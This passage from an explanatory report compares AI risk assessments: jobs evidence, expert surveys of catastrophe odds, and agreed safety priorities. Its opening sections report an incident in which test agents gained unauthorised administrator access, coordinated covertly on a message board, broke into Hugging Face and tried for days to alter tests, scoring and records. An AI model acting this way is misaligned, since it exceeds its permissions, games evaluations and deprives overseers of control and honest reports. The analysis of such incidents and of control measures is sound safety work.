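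Tucker and colleagues' last objection to the framing is that the panel does not follow its own warning about language. The panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it then describes agents as, for example, willingly making a sacrifice for the group. Tucker and colleagues regard an agent's reasoning text as plausible output given its training and context, and therefore as poor evidence of intention.

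In July, before the brief appeared, Salvaggio (2026) made a related criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel's first report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but its definition of AI does not mention the people who develop and train the systems. Salvaggio expects policies based on that definition to overlook those people too.

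METR's chronology gives the critics considerable support. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system by 26 June. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and addressed the weakness. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were again communicating without permission. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters for these tests, which is reasonable when measuring hacking ability but makes reliable isolation even more important.

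Other findings count against the claim that the system simply did what it was built to do. The instructions restricted each agent to one approach and warned that any other would fail. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR also notes reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Tucker and colleagues can answer, perhaps correctly, that several companies are careless in the same way. But if similar behaviour appears at different companies and in different tests, the models may have something in common.

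The warning about reasoning text is sound, especially for words like "sacrifice", but it weakens the main finding less. The agents spent days trying to alter the tests, the scoring and the records, which fits their stated concern with the scorer. An investigator could infer that aim from these actions without attributing a mind to the agents.

### Why the diagnosis changes the remedy

The panel published its brief two weeks before Tucker and colleagues' article, but the brief already addresses some of their objections. The panel identifies neglected security as the immediate lesson. It also writes that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", so it does not treat the company as blameless for misalignment. Because neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, the panel favours several layers of protection.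 Qinghua Lu, a panel member, calls for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it.

The panel agrees that making companies pay for unsafe activity is an established way to encourage care, and it discusses a role for insurers. It sees difficulties in applying liability to advanced AI because courts would have to determine what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and the losses might be too large for one firm to cover.

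Tucker and colleagues would start with the company's liability anyway. The victim, Hugging Face, and the developer, OpenAI, are both identifiable, and one can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care without first settling a dispute about human extinction. A firm that expects to pay for a break-in has reason to isolate its tests properly, repair faulty tasks and stop a run when something looks wrong, all of which it can do now. For incidents of this size, the critics have the stronger case about where to begin.

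If misalignment is the main problem, better isolation is only a partial fix. Isolation might well have prevented this incident, but the model would still have had the same tendencies when a customer later gave it passwords and a difficult job. The remedy would also include changing how developers reward models, finding ways to detect hidden aims, and tracing misbehaviour to its source. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

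The case for working on alignment also grows stronger as agents become more capable. Isolation protects people only while they can build barriers that agents cannot get through, and the panel doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them. Liability can deter carelessness, but compensation might be worth very little after a severe and lasting loss of control.

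The remedies can support each other. Evidence about how a developer trained its model would help a court decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and liability gives a developer more reason to pay for safer training. But OpenAI and METR excluded from the investigation both how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Outsiders would need evidence on both to judge how much of the incident each diagnosis explains.

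## Social and economic harms: where the assessments differ most in scope

Discrimination, surveillance, environmental damage and the concentration of power feature prominently in the UN panel's report, but Bengio and colleagues largely leave them to others. Both assessments cover jobs and mental health, where the evidence is newer and researchers still dispute which effects AI has caused.

### Jobs and inequality

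If AI lets a firm produce the same output with fewer people, the firm may cut jobs or wages, unless lower prices raise demand enough that it still needs all its workers. Growth can also create new kinds of work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. Inequality may rise if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI and of the firms that use it. Inequality between countries may rise too. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

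The UN panel compares two studies. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other occupations. In Denmark, researchers found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Newer versions of both studies make this conclusion hard to defend.

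*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the American researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were therefore 89 at the end in the most exposed groups and 110 in the rest. The 19% figure is the gap between these, since 89 is 19% less than 110. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

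Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. It is largest where people use AI to replace tasks, not to help with them. All this points towards AI, but the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

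In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours as of December 2024. They also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the decline.

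The American figure comes from comparing occupations, while the Danish estimate of zero comes from comparing adopters with non-adopters. When researchers make the same comparison in both countries, the results are similar. Hiring and firing costs are also similar in the two countries, so comparing them would be a poor test of the panel's point about institutions.

The Danish result is instead a strong, though not decisive, objection to blaming AI for the decline. If chatbots were replacing young workers, the decline should be steepest where employers use chatbots. But a firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, or because it is losing business to a competitor that already uses it. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones.

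Norway is a useful third case because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). The Norwegian university NTNU reports that researchers there found a similar tendency among young workers, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among Americans aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree had not risen significantly in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. This is compatible with the payroll data, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job less exposed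 to AI is not unemployed.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that job prospects are worsening for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. There is no sign of mass job loss. Company announcements are unreliable evidence of AI's effect on jobs because some firms exaggerate AI's role in their layoffs, which the UN panel calls "AI washing".

### What the economic forecasters disagree about

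The panel also draws on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. Respondents gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the US economy under each. The scenarios range from AI as a capable assistant (slow) to AI that surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks (rapid).

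A consistent forecaster's overall prediction is the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Two forecasters can therefore disagree because they expect different rates of AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different economic effects. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources and found that differences over economic effects explain most of the long-run disagreement among experts. This is what the UN panel means by saying that most disagreement is "within scenarios, not between them".

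Suppose one economist expects 64% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 61% if it is rapid. Another expects 56% and 49%. Their average forecast is 60% in the slow scenario and 55% in the rapid one, a difference of five points. But the two economists differ from each other by eight points in the slow scenario and twelve in the rapid one, so most of their disagreement would remain even if they knew how fast AI would advance.

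The forecasts also vary more widely if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62% now, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

The panel goes too far when it adds that the debate is not about "whether AI advances". Economists on average gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, which leaves almost 39% for slow progress. They are unsure about the pace, though this explains less of their disagreement about the economy. The panel also describes a median forecast of 1.2% annual productivity growth as AI's contribution, but its own footnote defines the figure as overall productivity growth.

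If the finding is right, governments would need to know how firms use AI models and what happens to their workers, because better tests of the models alone will not settle the argument about jobs. The panel therefore wants national statistics offices to get more data from AI developers.

### Concentration of power and unequal access

The UN panel treats concentrated power as both an economic and a political danger. A few firms can charge high prices and decide which safeguards to use and when to release a model. They may also gain influence over their regulators. A government could use powerful AI to monitor and control its opponents, and a country that supplies computing power could pressure others by threatening to withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues have no section on this risk, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that their report covers it.

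The panel's strongest evidence is that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures show that control over AI is concentrated, but the political abuse the panel fears is still mostly a prediction.

Concentration leaves other countries relying on systems they cannot inspect or fully adapt. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The panel argues that more access would not be enough, because AI works badly in most languages. One of its examples is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and led to patients being told that they had received intravenous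 insecticides instead of antibiotics.

Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Unequal access is therefore partly a security problem, because an attacker can choose the language with the weakest safeguards.

### The environment, discrimination and surveillance

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report still covered bias, privacy and the environment, and the EU's Code of Practice lists them among its further examples.

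AI harms the environment through the electricity and water that data centres use, the mining of minerals for chips, and discarded hardware. The panel says these effects are growing, but it gives no total for any of them and lists the subject as an evidence gap because nobody measures them in a standard way. The best indication of their scale is an indirect one, capital spending by the largest US data-centre companies, which is projected to rise from about $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026. Emissions may rise more slowly than spending, since they depend on how efficient the equipment is and where its power comes from.

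Discrimination can arise when developers train a system on biased data or test it poorly, and an employer or public body then relies on it to make decisions about people. The panel cites studies of this but no estimate of how often it happens. It does give a figure for deepfakes, writing that about 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women.

AI also makes surveillance cheaper, because a government or company no longer needs a person to watch every camera or read every message. The panel warns that this allows monitoring of whole populations, but does not estimate how many people it affects.

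### Children and mental health

AI apps can now turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image. The UN panel cites an estimate that this has happened to 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. The number is uncertain, but AI's role is clear because the app makes the image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025.

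The role of AI in mental illness is harder to establish. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and chatbots have learned to flatter their users, which can reinforce delusions or suicidal thoughts. The panel writes that such flattery "has been linked to" severe incidents, including deaths. Its evidence includes lawsuits and testimony to the US Congress by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died after long conversations with a chatbot. In February, Bengio and colleagues, who treat the subject as a risk to human autonomy, found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

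These statements are compatible because a link need not be a cause. Bengio and colleagues also report OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Many of them may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT, and people with existing problems seem to use chatbots more. A chatbot that handles delusions badly could still harm many people. Restrictions also have drawbacks, because chatbots designed for mental health care can modestly reduce depression.

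### A definition of AI without developers

Salvaggio's complaint that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it also concerns scope. He notes that in 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as having "human-defined objectives" and being "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023, and EU legislators restored only "designed to operate". The UN panel removed that phrase again and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers. Salvaggio argues that this makes autonomy look like a natural property of the machine when it is a developer's choice.

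There is a good case for a neutral definition. A definition has to identify which systems a policy covers, and other provisions can assign responsibility for them. EU law no longer refers to human-defined objectives, yet it still requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A definition that required such objectives could even help a careless company argue that a system pursuing an unintended goal wasn't covered. Salvaggio himself accepts that some imprecision helps policy keep up with the technology.

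However, the panel's report, unlike a law, has no later clauses that assign duties. Its definition could mention that people design and train these systems and still not be limited to any particular technology. The omission is a weakness, but probably a small one, since the panel says elsewhere that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

### Wide lists and narrow lists

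Bengio and colleagues narrowed their list because they think careful analysis is most valuable where scientists know least, and because other bodies cover the broader harms. Another argument for a short list is that officials have limited time, and society can learn from a biased hiring system and correct it but might not recover from a pandemic or a lasting loss of control. A long list can also be shallow. The UN panel gives biological misuse a few lines, while Bengio and colleagues give it a full section.

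Supporters of a wide list can reply that sexual deepfakes and dangerous mistranslations are hurting people now, often people with little influence over AI companies. Leaving out a harm is safe only if another assessment examines it as thoroughly, and none has yet. The panel wrote its report in about six weeks and gave discrimination only a few sentences. Salvaggio adds that warnings about catastrophe advertise the power of AI products and draw attention away from the companies that make them.

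The panel's conduct is some evidence against the fear that a wide remit would dilute its attention to possible catastrophes. In July it named the environment and child safety among the subjects of its planned briefs, but after the break-in at Hugging Face it devoted the first brief to loss of control and left the harms already under way for later.

A narrow list can also include harms that are not catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues, for example, include a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after three months of working with it. Severity is also a poor reason to leave out social harms altogether, since experts in the Delphi study expected several of them to persist even after mitigation. There is a stronger case for a wide list that grades each harm by its severity and the strength of the evidence, so that officials can see which harms are urgent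 and which need more research.

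## How experts rank the risks, and how far apart they are

Most of the worst outcomes on these lists haven't happened, so estimates of their severity depend on expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues made the fullest attempt to collect that judgement in their Delphi study of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. On average, their experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates below 1% for a similar period. The estimates differ partly because the researchers used different definitions of catastrophe and different ways of summarising the answers, but some real disagreement remains.

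### How the Delphi study worked

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They answered in three rounds from September to November 2025 and could revise their ratings in the later rounds. In total, 214 people completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

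For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who expected substantial harm but feared catastrophe could put 60 points on "substantial" and 15 on "catastrophic". The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Substantial harm means 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm means up to a million deaths or a loss of up to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a comparably grave effect such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

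These thresholds represent different levels of harm. A loss of $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the listed risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also concede that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who both gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may therefore have had very different events in mind.

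### The ranking

The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, and the average chance that each causes a catastrophe by late 2030.

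| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

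"Competitive dynamics" refers to races in which companies or states release unsafe systems, and "false information" covers only inadvertent errors.

The order of these five means little, because their average severity differs by only 0.05 points. Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would also produce a different list. AI systems that pursue their own goals are not in the top five, yet the experts gave them about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the chance they gave false information. The rankings can differ because a risk that regularly does moderate harm can have the same average severity as one that is usually mild but occasionally disastrous. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide for worst-case planning than the ranking by average severity.

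With mitigations, average severity fell for all 24 risks, but each still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five had more than a 10% chance. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. In their comments, some experts blamed causes that changes to a model can't remove, such as AI companies often being the best placed to profit from what they build.

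Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigation scenario short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing law. The results suggest that experts expect moderate efforts to help but not to be enough. Because the scenario was so open, the results can't show which measures would work. A large fall in an estimate, such as the one from 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics, doesn't prove that the risk is easy to reduce, because a high estimate has further to fall.

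### What an average can hide

Suppose ten experts rate a risk and their answers average 20%. All ten may have said 20%, or eight may have said 5% and two 80%. In the second case, most of the panel thought the risk was small. The median, or middle answer, is 20% in the first case and 5% in the second.

The Delphi panel looks more like the split panel. A 95% interval shows how precisely a survey has measured an average, and it would be very narrow if everyone gave the same answer. For dangerous capabilities, which 120 experts rated, the interval is nearly ten points wide. This implies a standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) of roughly 26 points, compared with 30 in the split example. We can't tell from the interval whether the experts form two camps or are spread more evenly.

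Saeri and colleagues also report that experts' severity scores cluster around "substantial", but that the experts disagree sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes are. The researchers did not test the severity ratings for consensus, so 10% and 20% are averages of the experts' views, not figures the experts agreed on.

The experts also have different priorities. Each could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, including risks outside their own field. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of the experts picked, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, an average of 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each one, so the leading choices have some real support.

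### Why the 18 probabilities can't be combined

Each of 18 risks has an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability. If each chance were exactly 10% and all the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, so the separate estimates do not establish that a catastrophe is almost certain.

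One reason is that a single event can count under several headings. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone start a pandemic, the deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. The risks also share causes, such as rapid progress in AI, which would make many of them worse at once. The experts' errors may be correlated too, since a panel that is too pessimistic about one risk is probably too pessimistic about the others.

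If the 18 catastrophes could only happen together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one. The published averages are therefore compatible with a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from about 22% to near certainty.

### Who is most exposed, and who should act

The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They rated seven groups on five-point scales, and here Saeri and colleagues did test for consensus. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and a minimum share to match it exactly. The study gives that minimum share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.

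Experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, typically with a 2. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", the study's term for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks, while the public had 2 or 3. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

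This division is normal in other industries. Passengers are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Binding standards and liability give aircraft makers strong reasons to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues argue that these protections are new or missing for AI, so a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit.

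Consensus was most common at the ends of the scale. The experts reached it in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule may explain some of this difference. A median of 5, the top of the scale, means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which nearly meets the requirement for exact matches. But the requirement for ratings within one point of the median is harder to meet there, because only 4 and 5 count. So experts probably do agree more about the clearest cases.

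Better evidence could settle some of the remaining disagreements, such as who is exposed to a risk, but not others, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers do. The responsibility scale also combines who is able to act, who ought to act, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen, so experts who rated governments as highly responsible may have meant any of these.

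### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

The Delphi experts chose to work on AI risk and chose to take part, so the sample probably favours people who worry about it. Of those whose region is known, 79% came from Europe or North America, and only two came from Africa. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

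Estimates of catastrophic risk depend at least as much on how catastrophe is defined as on which experts are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used two thresholds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The second threshold was a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate of that risk for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%.

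The same institute used the 10% threshold in a 2022 tournament. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster in that tournament gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2.13% chance by 2100. The median AI expert gave it a 0.35% chance by 2030 and a 12% chance by 2100.

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the one million deaths that count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. A risk could also reach the Delphi threshold without killing anyone, through financial loss or political harm. The tournament figures are medians, while the Delphi figures are means. In the split-panel example, that choice alone accounts for the difference between 5% and 20%.

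These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The 2026 forecasters thought that if AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62%, this gives an overall chance of roughly 15%. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was far stricter. They could also count harms to democracy or privacy, but some of the difference is probably because they were more pessimistic.

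A good record of past predictions would help readers decide which forecasters to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 questions from 2022 that now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

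This is a reason to be wary of the lowest risk estimates, because people who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate its dangers. But it is not a strong reason to prefer the experts, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

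The experts and superforecasters agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both gave AI the largest share, although the experts' estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters'. This may be because both thought work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on dangers such as nuclear war.

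### What the experts disagree about

Experts could disagree because some know less about the subject, because they expect different outcomes, or because they have different values. More information would help with the first cause but do little to resolve differences in values.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 10% of those invited responded. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, because they thought it will develop a drive to preserve itself without anyone designing one.

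Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a risk can deserve researchers' concern and still be smaller than people generally claim.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. 63% of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

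The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to study it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, who were both more familiar with the concepts and more worried, came from a single fellowship programme. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technological risks, and found no clear effect on their views. A few minutes' reading can teach only a little, but one might expect it to shift views somewhat if unfamiliarity were the main explanation.

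*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies arguments instead of survey answers. It uses 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the reasons for them, and a third combined the results, producing 1,943 conclusions. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and classified the claims on which the two sides contradicted each other.

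On existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. The rest were about definitions. On jobs, 47.8% were about forecasts and 37.8% about causes. In both debates, people disagreed about facts and values less often than expected, given how often these came up in their arguments.

Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions. Some guests accepted that a chatbot can make people less lonely but doubted that this counts as a real relationship. But there were few such arguments, and the difference was not statistically significant.

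Field notes that computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and its benefits to spread widely, so that people can develop defences as problems appear. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that keeping a superintelligent system safe forever would be like writing the most complex program ever made without a single error, and that people could not correct a mistake that caused their extinction.

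The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had similar disputes. Hadshar reports that sceptics thought killing so many people would be extremely difficult, since millions live in remote places and people would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system could use many methods, such as biological weapons, and might need to succeed only once. The forecasters also disagreed about whether people would let AI run critical systems. Some thought this would look too dangerous, while others expected the efficiency gains to be too tempting.

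Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. They also often leave their values unstated. The models inferred these missing steps, and two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no objection to 196. Koçak and colleagues cite further support from a project that brought opposing experts together for months and also found that differences in values were not the main cause of the dispute.

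If experts mainly disagree about causes and forecasts, evidence should in principle bring them closer, but it may take a long time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, people concerned about AI and sceptics differed by roughly 20 percentage points in their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered soon and might change the participants' minds, but they expected the most useful of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

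The groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Even the sceptics therefore thought it quite possible that AI would eventually do great harm, though they were much less convinced that it would cause an existential catastrophe.

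## Which responses experts agree on

Experts who give very different odds of an AI catastrophe can still want some of the same precautions. They agree most about doing more research and building better tests. Incident reporting, layered safeguards and independent audits also have wide support. Experts are more divided over binding limits on models, and most divided over slowing or halting development. No single survey covers all of these responses, so this ranking is based on several partial surveys, jointly written documents and public statements. The evidence is better for the responses with the most and least agreement than for those in between.

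### What the surveys asked

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies trying to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. Fifty-one specialists replied, and on average they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and have teams attack the models to find weaknesses. The survey was small and is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents who thought labs should do something also did not necessarily want a law requiring it.

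In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues had 76 experts judge 27 measures for reducing systemic risks, in the EU's sense of large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The experts favored three measures most: incident reports combined with sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Each had more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas surveyed, and more than 40% of the experts included each in their preferred combination of measures. Audits did about as well as incident reporting in this survey, so the case for ranking them lower depends on how much remains unsettled about how to carry them out.

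A much larger survey covers responses at both ends of the order. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose something slower than the current rate, 27% the current rate and 38% something faster. These answers are three years old, and many respondents may have changed their minds since AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The more recent Delphi study doesn't show which measures experts now support, because its mitigation scenario didn't specify any.

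### Research and testing

The best recent evidence of agreement on research is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting that Singapore held in May 2026 and updates the previous year's agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all as individuals. Some work for American companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and others for Chinese ones, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also took part, along with academics and campaigners.

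The research agenda has four areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm could follow, including tests that still work when a model recognises them.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and verify the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves.
- Societal resilience covers preparing for the failures that get through, for instance by repairing vulnerable software faster. It became a separate area in 2026 because the number of incidents had grown.

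A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, drawing on what developers already do.

| Stage | Principle | Meaning in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | An agent gets only the access its task requires |
| Design | Traceable identity | People can link an action to a particular agent |
| Design | Auditability | Records let an outsider reconstruct what the agent did |
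| Testing | Validated deployment | Developers check that the agent works before they release it |
| Testing | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands manipulation, such as instructions hidden in a web page |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Agents that work together do not create new failures |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Checks continue while the agent is working |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can stop the agent partway through a task |
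| Operation | Legibility | People can follow what the agent is doing and why |
| Operation | Human oversight | People supervise the agent and can overrule it |

Some of these responses are much easier to apply than others. Limiting an agent's access is ordinary security practice, but Casper and Mindermann describe multi-agent systems as a subject of ongoing research. The break-in at Hugging Face involved both excessive access and unplanned cooperation between agents.

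The document records points of broad agreement after several rounds of comments. This is weaker evidence than a count of how many participants backed each priority. The document also isn't independent of the International AI Safety Report, because the two share several contributors and the report was one of the starting points for the agenda.

### Why it is easier to agree on what to study

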